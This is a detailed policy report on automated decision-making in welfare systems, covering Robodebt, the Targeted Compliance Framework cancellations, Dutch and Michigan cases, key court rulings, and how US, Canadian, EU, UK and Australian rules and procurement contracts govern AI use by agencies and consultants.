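Under Recommendation 17.2, the Commonwealth should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making systems. The body could examine their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

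Access to the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because any welfare lawyer who saw the instruction to divide by 26 could have spotted the problem. But it might not have been enough, since critics were publicly attacking the averaging by the end of 2016 and the scheme continued for almost three more years. A body with its own power to audit would have depended less on what DHS and DSS chose to tell it, so it would address the failure of 2017 more directly.

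Both recommendations apply to automated decision-making. They would cover the code used to penalise a job seeker, but as worded they would not clearly cover a consultant's AI-assisted review of that code.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, and later introduced bills in response to some of them. It rejected a further proposal, made in Holmes's closing remarks, to repeal the blanket exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law. Because of that exemption, officials felt safe with PwC's slides but uneasy about its report. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judged that the reforms protected individuals better and had some untested promise against systemic harm, but did little about its deeper structural causes.

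### Payments cancelled under the Targeted Compliance Framework

The unlawful cancellations in the TCF, the penalty system that Deloitte later reviewed, arose from a legal change in which Parliament replaced "must" with "may". Until April 2022, the government had to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently missed obligations without a reasonable excuse. From then on, an official who rejected a job seeker's excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response, for instance if the job seeker had missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon.

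Because nobody changed the computer system, it still cancelled a job seeker's payment as soon as an officer recorded that the person, in the last stage of the penalty process, had no reasonable excuse. Officers never considered the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that cancelling payments this way was unlawful. The system made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused them in July 2024.

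DEWR had drafted the amendment itself, believing it would support existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". DEWR replied that it intended no change to the process, and there is no record that Services Australia pursued the matter.

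Quality checks also missed the error. DEWR tested whether its code matched its business rules, but the Ombudsman saw no assurance that anyone tested the rules against the law. Services Australia had a system for identifying decisions that lacked support in legislation, but its staff believed that legislation supported automatic cancellation. Code can match the business rules every time even when the rules are unlawful, so an AI tool that compared the two would also have found nothing wrong.

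Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. Two months earlier, Holmes had condemned the habit of leaving legal advice in draft. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and kept cancelling payments until July. The lawyers finalised their advice in September 2024.

The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to set up a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on issues such as natural justice, bias and privacy. More than three years later, the framework did not exist. DEWR said it had waited after the Royal Commission to stay consistent with the government's broader work on automated decisions, a reform meant to prevent another Robodebt.

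In its second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, compared with about 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations compensated only people whose payments it thought would have continued if the decision had been made lawfully, and expected anyone who disagreed to supply evidence about events up to three years old, an approach the Ombudsman called unfair.

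The same report contains some evidence in favour of human review. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia officers investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people already facing financial penalties, and overturned 27% after speaking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement. The figure doesn't measure how often the officers were right, but thousands of people avoided a penalty because an officer heard their explanation. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations addressed to the department. The government also promised A$44 million to repair the system, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

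The Ombudsman's first report, published in August 2025, cited Deloitte's review as confirmation of many of its own findings. The review's false references came to light that same month. The Ombudsman's legal finding holds without the review, because it rests on the wording of the Act and the agencies' own answers. Even so, the body that oversees the department had cited a report made partly with AI within weeks of its completion.

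### The Netherlands and Michigan

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a machine-learning model to give benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that officials received no explanation of why it had selected a case. If officials found a fault, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority could reclaim the entire benefit. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

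Early official estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 30,000. These figures do not measure the model's error rate, because many parents came under suspicion in other ways, such as through investigations of their childcare agencies, and the all-or-nothing rule ruined families however the tax authority had selected them. The Dutch data protection authority separately fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

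The officials who reviewed the high-risk cases had the power to act but no way to judge whether a risk score made sense. Other checks also failed. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

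Starting in October 2013, Michigan's MiDAS system searched for fraud in unemployment claims by comparing them with employers' records and flagging discrepancies. One of its methods, which closely resembled Robodebt's, spread the pay an employer had reported for a whole quarter across the individual weeks, so someone who had truthfully reported no income in a week of unemployment appeared to have lied. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

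Michigan's later review covered 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. Among roughly 31,000 other cases in which staff had played some part, about 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure the effect of staff involvement. But a 44% error rate with staff involved suggests that human review, as Michigan practised it, was a weak safeguard. The state stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

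### When a score or a report counts as a decision

Officials in these cases could say that a computer only flagged a person and somebody else decided. European judges have begun to examine whether the two steps are really separate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions where a contract requires them, the person consents, or a law with suitable safeguards permits them.

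In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender refused credit to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It maintained that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the agency would not have to provide one and the lender would not have the information to do so.

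A welfare agency that buys risk scores from a supplier and nearly always follows them would present similar facts. But the court did not say how strongly a decision must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and it left the German courts to decide whether national law permitted the scoring. The ruling also concerns a score for an identified person. Deloitte's review did not score any job seekers, so the reasoning would not cover a report like it, even one that changed payments for thousands of people.

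Australian law has defined a decision more narrowly. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter recorded no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Parliament can set a different rule, and has done so for social security, where the law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as one made by the department's secretary. A job seeker can therefore at least challenge it.

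The District Court of The Hague's February 2020 ruling on SyRI concerned an earlier stage, the selection of people for investigation. SyRI was a Dutch system that let public bodies combine records on matters such as work, benefits, tax and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups sued, and the government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then evade it. As a result, the judges could not establish how complex the model was.

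In the SyRI case, the court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it imposed no penalty. It ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights because nobody outside the government could adequately verify how the system worked, and the government did not automatically tell people they had been flagged. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, and did not decide whether SyRI fell under the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. It also did not find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, because it had no way to check. The government did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

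### How much an agency must explain

Once something counts as an automated decision, the GDPR entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, gave her little explanation, citing trade secrecy.

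In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that a woman assessed by a firm's automated system was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Neither a formula nor a long description of every step would be enough. The firm could instead tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. In Robodebt, that would have meant telling someone that her debt would disappear if DHS used her actual fortnightly pay. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The person may therefore never see the model itself, and she receives information only if she asks for it.

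Explanations of this kind help people contest their own result. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an American court considered the separate question of whether the model itself is sound. Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, gives adults with developmental disabilities a budget for support at home. In 2011 the state began using a new formula, and many budgets fell. The letters it sent did not explain why. When a group of recipients sued, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, but the court made the state disclose it.

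The recipients' lawyers could then examine how Idaho had built the formula. One of them, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, later recalled that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, and fitted the formula to the rest. A federal appeals court upheld an order against cutting budgets without adequate notice. In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula itself produced arbitrary results and so deprived people of their benefits without the due process that the US Constitution requires. He ordered the state to correct the formula, test it regularly and give people more help with appeals.

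Winmill did not object to formulas in general, and his ruling does not bind courts elsewhere because it came from a trial court. The constitutional argument also depended on the recipients already having a right to the benefit, so it would be harder to make for someone whose first application an algorithm had rejected. The recipients needed a class action and expert evidence to get a court to examine the state's data, and the ruling came more than four years after they sued in January 2012.

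## What government rules require for high-impact uses of AI

People whose care budgets fell in Idaho had to sue before anyone outside the state examined its formula. Several governments now require agencies to examine an AI system before using it on anyone. The required checks are fairly similar, but the conditions that trigger them differ a good deal, and an agency whose use of AI doesn't meet those conditions can skip the checks. The texts of these rules show what agencies must do, but not whether they comply.

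Two examples show how government rules differ. In the first, a benefits agency uses a machine-learning model to score each claimant's risk of overpayment, and an official sees the score before deciding whether to cut the benefit. In the second, a consultant uses a language model to check whether the rules coded into a penalty system match the law, then reports to the department, much as Deloitte did for DEWR.

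### The "principal basis" test in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, set the rules for US federal agencies. Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees those agencies for the president. His memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and pushes agencies to adopt AI faster. Its stricter requirements apply only to "high-impact AI", whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's civil rights, health or access to critical government services.

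Vought also listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding on applications for critical federal benefits, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and deciding penalties in benefit programmes. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. But the presumption covers only AI that is already a principal basis for a decision or action, so it is weaker than the list suggests. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without meeting that test.

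M-25-21 does not specify how heavily officials must rely on an output before it becomes a principal basis, much as the EU court in *SCHUFA* left open how strongly a lender must draw on a credit score. A system can fall under the rules even if an official makes the final decision. The claimant score would therefore count if officials usually followed it. If they read every file and treated the score as one clue among several, the agency could argue that it did not count, and the agency makes that judgement about its own system.

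The consultant's report is harder to classify. M-25-21 covers AI used on behalf of an agency as well as by it, so hiring a supplier does not automatically exempt the agency. Most agencies would probably conclude that the report does not meet the high-impact test, because consultants, officials and a separate computer system all come between the model and the job seeker. One could argue, however, that if a department keeps a faulty rule because a language model misread the code, the model's output is a principal basis for every penalty that follows. Vought took a broader view in a passage on how risks arise, which includes AI that "merely informs" a decision and cases where the people involved do not know how far AI influenced it, but the passage imposes no duties.

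Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

- Test the system before deployment in ways that reflect real outcomes. An agency without access to the code can put cases to the system and study the answers.
- Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights.
- Monitor the system for declining performance and harmful effects.
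- Train the staff who operate it to interpret its output.
- Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

M-25-21 requires someone who took no part in developing the system to review the impact assessment. The reviewer works inside the agency and sends comments to the official who signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can see the files and may know the programme well, but answers to the same agency head as the people who built the system. The agency does not have to publish the assessment or the comments, though outsiders do get a yearly inventory of AI uses.

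An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

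Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. A claimant cannot enforce these requirements in court using the memorandum alone, because a footnote states that it creates no rights for the public.

M-25-21's definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. It would not have covered Robodebt's instruction to divide annual income by 26, or the code that cancelled payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework. A language model that reviewed that code would still count as AI.

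### Canada's rules on supporting a decision

Canada's rules apply more broadly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

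According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that give an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of a client's file, regardless of how much weight the officer gives the output. This clearly includes the claimant score. It also includes a chatbot that suggests a course of action to an officer, which the American test might well not cover.

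Canada's rules also depend less on the technology used. They cover systems built on human-written rules if the systems replace or assist an official's judgement, but not those that only apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. They would probably have covered Robodebt, because averaging replaced an officer's judgement about what a person had earned in a given fortnight. Canada also covers pilots whose results affect real clients, whereas the US exempts many pilots.

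Before launch, officials complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score assigns the system one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with permanent effects. Under the directive's April 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III systems need approval from the department's most senior official, while Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

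In Canada, the department must publish the results of the assessment. From Level II upwards, it must also get the system peer reviewed and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. Levels II and III require at least one qualified expert, and Level IV requires at least two. These reviewers may come from a university, a non-governmental organisation or a public body, and the wording does not clearly exclude the department's own staff. They examine the system itself, while the American reviewer examines the agency's assessment of it. As an alternative to the peer review, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

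Departments must give clients an explanation and tell them what appeal options they have, but the directive creates no new appeal. A department that breaks the directive faces whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. Some institutions are exempt because of their own legislation, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits and collects tax.

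The consultant's report falls outside the directive because it assesses a penalty system rather than a client. The Government of Canada excludes research, programme evaluation and document drafting because they do not directly affect anyone's rights, but it suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions. A contracted supplier can also serve as a peer reviewer, so a firm could use a language model to review a benefits system without anyone having to assess the language model.

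### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The list in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes AI intended to help public authorities, or others acting for them, evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Coverage depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, so an agency has less room to argue about how much its officials rely on the output.

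Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The exceptions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. They do not apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. The claimant score does this, so it is high-risk even if officials give it little weight.

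The consultant's language model evaluates code, not claimants, so it is probably not on the list. If a regulator thought it was close enough to eligibility decisions to be covered, the consultant could call the analysis preparatory.

Four articles of the EU AI Act matter most for a benefits authority. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to competent people with real authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. Article 27 requires it to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system and notify a regulator of the results. Article 49 requires it to register its use in an EU database, where the public can see a summary of that assessment. Article 86 lets a person who believes a significant decision has harmed them ask what role the AI played and what the main grounds for the decision were.

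Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of AI systems used in benefits decisions can certify their own compliance without an independent reviewer. The Act provides for large fines, but each member state decides whether they apply to its public authorities.

The EU's duties for benefits systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, claimants can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as a default prohibition on solely automated decisions.

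### Britain's separate rules for records and data

British requirements are spread across several documents. The UK Government's AI Playbook advises civil servants on topics including quality assurance, governance and risk. It is guidance, so it gives claimants no rights.

UK government departments must also publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for tools that influence "specific operational decisions about individuals, organisations or groups", such as a model whose scores help to determine eligibility for benefits. Analytical models that support broad policy usually fall under the Aqua Book, the government's guide to checking the quality of analysis. The standard therefore requires a public record for the claimant score but not for the consultant's report. Officials deliberately left out analysis that supports broad policy because they thought other rules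 covered it.

Data protection law gives individuals rights, but fewer than it used to. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that new provisions replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, changing a general ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, into permission with safeguards. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* says the safeguards apply only where a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the person must be told of the automated decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

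An official looks at the claimant score before deciding, so these rights depend on what the official does with it. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, treats human involvement as real only if the official understands the basis of the output and has the authority to overrule it. If an official approves nearly every score without thinking, the decision is still solely automated and the claimant keeps her rights. But she can't see how carefully the official read her file, so she may not know she has them.

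The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), Burges Salmon expected the code before the end of the year. The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a private member's bill from the 2024–26 session, went further by proposing compulsory impact assessments for public authorities.

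### Australia's AI policy

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which sets digital policy for Australia's federal agencies, updated its policy on responsible AI with effect from 15 December 2025. Under the policy, a use of AI is in scope if it meets any one of several criteria. One is that the AI could do people "more than insignificant harm", whether it works as intended, breaks down or is misused. Another is that it "will materially influence administrative decisions". ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers, lists two others: affecting the public without human review, and using sensitive or classified data.

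Agencies must check every new use against these criteria during the design stage and document the check. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* gives agencies a year from the policy's start, until mid-December 2026, to begin these checks, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses. An in-scope use needs a full impact assessment before deployment and an entry in the agency's internal register. If the assessment rates the use's inherent risk as high, a board or senior executive must oversee the use, the agency must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency, and it must be reviewed at least once a year. That section of the policy does not require an independent reviewer, publication of the assessment or an appeal, and it specifies no penalty.

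The claimant score is clearly in scope. The consultant's report may be too, because a language model that missed an unlawful penalty rule could cause job seekers more than insignificant harm. Of the five national and EU regimes, this is the only one whose wording could comfortably cover the report.

It can be hard to tell whether a supplier's use of AI counts as the agency's own. When the Digital Transformation Agency announced the policy, it said that agencies "may" use its assessment tool for purchases in which suppliers use AI, which sounds optional. DEWR licensed and hosted the tool that Deloitte used to analyse the department's code, so under today's policy DEWR could hardly have denied that this was a departmental use of AI. But MyAssist, which Deloitte blamed for the false references, was the firm's own platform. An agency could reasonably leave a tool like that out of its register,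 and could hardly include it unless it knew the supplier was using it.

### Automated decisions in the NDIS

The policy is an administrative instruction, and Australia has no general law on automated decisions. Parliament has instead authorised computers to make decisions under one Act at a time. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee that there were 46 such provisions by 2024, many without any safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) says federal drafters now expect new provisions to include transparency requirements and safeguards.

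Parliament added another set of provisions on 19 August 2026, when it passed a bill changing the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for about 774,000 people with disability. The bill became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The new law allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, including action that requires discretion or an evaluative judgement. Brennan and her colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretion.

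The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive first authorises the program in writing. If the action involves judgement, she must also make a standard operating procedure, which resembles a decision tree. It lists circumstances objective enough for a computer to recognise and the outcome that always follows from each. All other cases go to a staff member. In the department's example, the computer can approve a claim for a cheap item of assistive technology that appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan.

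Amendments made in the lower house require the agency to publish the proposed procedure on its website a week before making it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) also records a promise of an independent review of the whole law in 2029. Publishing the procedure could be valuable because an objective rule can still be wrong, as Robodebt's averaging was.

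Parliament initially authorised automation for grouping the supports in some plans and for handling claims and payments. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day and could not do so by hand. The minister can extend automation to other parts of the Act through an instrument that Parliament may overturn, and officials are already considering automating checks of age and residency. This power worries critics most. In an article published by the University of Technology Sydney (2026), Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher warned that the law would let a computer decide a disabled person's support needs. Computers can't yet make that decision, but the government could allow it without a new Act.

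Santow and Sacher also argued that automation removes the usual internal review by a more senior officer and leaves the chief executive to intervene at her discretion. The department replies that existing review rights continue and that the chief executive may conduct the internal review herself. That answer is fair on paper, but only the chief executive can use the new power to replace a computer's decision, because the law forbids her to delegate it. With several hundred thousand claims a day, one person's power to intervene cannot be a routine safeguard, which is presumably why Brennan and colleagues wanted ordinary officers to have it.

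The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that automated actions are lawful, and any notice the law already requires must tell the recipient that a computer took the action. These duties have little force, because an action is still valid if the chief executive breaches either of them. The department's reason for this rule is that payments to large numbers of people would otherwise be in doubt. A person can still go to court if the action itself was unlawful, as the cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework were.

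The department says that a program that only assists a human decision-maker generally needs no authorisation under this law, so the agency could show staff the claimant score without any published procedure. The law does not cover the consultant's report either, although the department lists testing, legal advice and independent assurance among the ways to keep automation lawful. An agency could commission an AI-assisted review to meet its duties, and the NDIS law would not require any check of the AI used in it.

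### Reforms still under way in Australia

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from late 2024, and in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By then the government was also under pressure over an aged-care tool that set people's funding levels and that human assessors could not override. The tool's results had drawn 834 requests for internal review.

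Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill rather than wait for the government. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported her speech introducing it, in which she said the government had accepted the royal commission's two recommendations on automation but implemented neither. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, humans could override high-risk ones, and people would have a right to fast review.

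Her bill would also require a risk assessment beforehand and would generally forbid automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary on OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems and could audit them, which would meet the royal commission's call for a monitoring body. OPAX lists no progress since the bill's introduction on 7 September, and the bill cannot pass the lower house without government votes. It deals with automated administrative action, so it would probably not cover the consultant's report.

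A smaller change, from 10 December 2026, will require organisations under the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) points out that the privacy regulator reads this broadly and that a human check of the output does not remove the duty. The agency therefore has to disclose the claimant score in its policy. The duty concerns programs that use personal information about the individual, and a code review need not use any, so the policy doesn't have to mention the consultant's report.

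This duty applies widely but requires little, since a general statement on a website does not tell a claimant that a score affected her own case. The government has supported a right to request meaningful information about automated decisions, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025) expected in a second round of privacy reform. The government released draft legislation on 31 August 2026, but its announcement, the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), emphasised matters such as fair data collection and a right to erasure.

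### Should the triggers be wider?

| | US: M-25-21 | Canada: directive | EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | UK: transparency records and data law | Australia: AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | System makes or supports a decision about a client | Purpose is on the high-risk list and no exception applies | Records: tool influences specific decisions. Data law: significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Any one of several criteria, including possible harm or material influence on decisions |
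| Assessment before use | Testing and impact assessment | Scored impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection assessment for high-risk use of personal data | Impact assessment |
| Independent reviewer | Agency employee outside the development team | One or two experts, from Level II | None for benefits systems | None specified | None specified |
| Publication | Inventory of uses; summaries of waivers | Assessment results and peer review or summary | Database entry with summary of assessment | Transparency record | Use-case register stays internal |
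| Appeal | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Information on existing options | Right to an explanation | Right to contest solely automated decisions | No new right |
| Sanction | Agency must stop non-compliant use | Treasury Board measures | Fines, if the member state applies them to authorities | Regulator can enforce data law | No penalty specified |
| Claimant score | Yes, if officials rely on it heavily | Yes | Yes | Record: yes. Data rights: only if human involvement is token | Yes |
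| Consultant's report | Probably not | No, but voluntary compliance suggested | Probably not | No | Possibly |

The Government of Canada left work like the consultant's out of these rules because it did not want to burden researchers or discourage departments from exploring what AI can do. If every AI-assisted evaluation needed a scored assessment and a published peer review, analysts might give up useful tools or use them without telling anyone.

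Many of the requirements also make little sense when there is no individual decision. A claimant whose benefit is cut can ask why and appeal, but a review of program code has no claimant to notify and no decision to reverse. Checking sources and testing outputs would suit such a review much better, and a government could require both through its rules on the quality of analysis, as Britain does with the Aqua Book.

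A narrow trigger is also easier to apply, because an agency knows whether it scores claimants. Almost any policy paper could eventually affect somebody, so if a rule covers every paper that might, officials have to decide for themselves which papers count and will be tempted to decide in whatever way saves them work.

But narrow triggers leave that temptation in place too. Under wording such as "a principal basis" and "preparatory task", an agency benefits from playing down what its AI does, and the agency or its supplier usually makes the first judgement about whether the trigger applies. Narrow triggers also fit poorly with how the damage happened in welfare systems. A reviewer who wrongly approves one faulty rule can do more harm than an official who misreads one claimant's score, yet a trigger based only on the individual decision gives the reviewer's mistake less weight.

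A rule can require a quick check for many uses of AI and more demanding steps for only a few, so governments don't have to choose between fully reviewing every use and reviewing only decisions. Australia's policy already works this way, with a short check for every new use, an impact assessment for some and a governing board for the riskiest. Officials could use a similar check to consider whether an error in the AI's work might change a rule that applies to thousands of people, but only if they knew that AI was involved. Deloitte had told DEWR about the code-analysis tool but not about the chatbot that filled in the footnotes, so DEWR could have run this check only on the first.

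## What procurement rules and contracts ask of suppliers

An agency can't check a supplier's use of AI unless it knows about it, and the contract is the obvious place to require disclosure. Before paying anything, the agency can require the supplier to name its AI tools, limit how it uses them and keep records. Several governments have begun to write such terms, but mostly for agencies that buy an AI system, and few of the terms cover agencies that buy a report prepared with AI.

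### How an agency buys advice

Australian federal departments buy most of their consultancy from the Management Advisory Services Panel, a list of firms that have signed a standard agreement. According to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026), these firms provide expert advice that "represents the independent view of the Service Provider" and helps an agency make decisions. The agency is therefore paying for the firm's judgement, and a paragraph that a language model wrote and nobody at the firm checked hardly represents that judgement.

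Suppose a department wants a penalty system reviewed. It sends one or more firms a request for quotes that describes the work and the deliverables. Each firm replies with a price, a team and a plan for the work. The department picks one and issues an order, and a contract exists once both sides have signed. The firm does the work, delivers its report and sends an invoice. Under the panel's order template, the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), the buying department then pays within five or 20 calendar days, depending on how the invoice arrives.

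An AI term in the request for quotes lets the department compare the firms' plans and turn down a risky one. An AI term in the order makes the winning firm's plan binding. If the last payment depends on the report passing a particular check, the firm has a reason to run that check first. Once the department has paid, it has to rely on the remedies in the general contract.

Software contracts often include an acceptance stage, when the buyer tests the product against agreed criteria before it has to pay. The 2023 version of the Department of Finance's standard agreement, the *Panel Head Agreement*, has 32 clauses, and none is about acceptance. Finance encourages agencies to link payments to milestones, so a department could withhold the last instalment until someone had opened every cited source, but it would have to come up with that condition itself. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI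 CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, for buying AI systems as an online service, includes an optional clause on acceptance testing and a right to defer payment. Departments therefore have a ready-made way to test a chatbot before paying for it, but not a report written with the same chatbot.

The panel agreement gives the buyer several remedies if an error comes to light later. The firm must correct its mistakes and, at no extra cost, help with any inquiry into its work, including a parliamentary one. The buyer can also rely on the agreement's ban on misleading conduct in relation to the services if the firm's explanation of an error turns out to be wrong. The buyer can terminate the contract, but this is little help once the firm has delivered the report and been paid. Finance can suspend a firm from the panel for a material breach, after giving reasons and a chance to put it right.

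Getting money back is harder for the department, because a professional liability scheme normally caps what the firm owes and the agreement excludes most indirect losses. The firm also owes less if the department contributed to the loss, and it could argue that officials did so by accepting a report without opening its sources.

These remedies belong to the government. A job seeker whose payment stopped because of a mistaken review is not a party to the contract and cannot use it to get her money back. If she brings a claim against the department and the firm was negligent, the firm may have to cover the department's costs.

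### Australia's terms for consultants who use AI

The Digital Transformation Agency published model clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, almost three months after DEWR engaged Deloitte. The Australian Government Solicitor helped to develop the clauses and explains them in a briefing, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). One set covers sellers who use AI while providing a service, such as a consultant preparing a report. The seller must get the buyer's approval, check the accuracy of the AI output and keep detailed records. A much longer set covers AI systems built for the government, with duties on fairness, human oversight and testing for false output. Buyers choose the clauses they want and adapt them, so none applies automatically.

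The Department of Finance later added similar duties to the templates for the advisory panel and for the People Panel, which agencies use for recruitment and temporary staff. It told suppliers, in a message released under freedom of information law, that it had advised agencies to use the new versions from then on.

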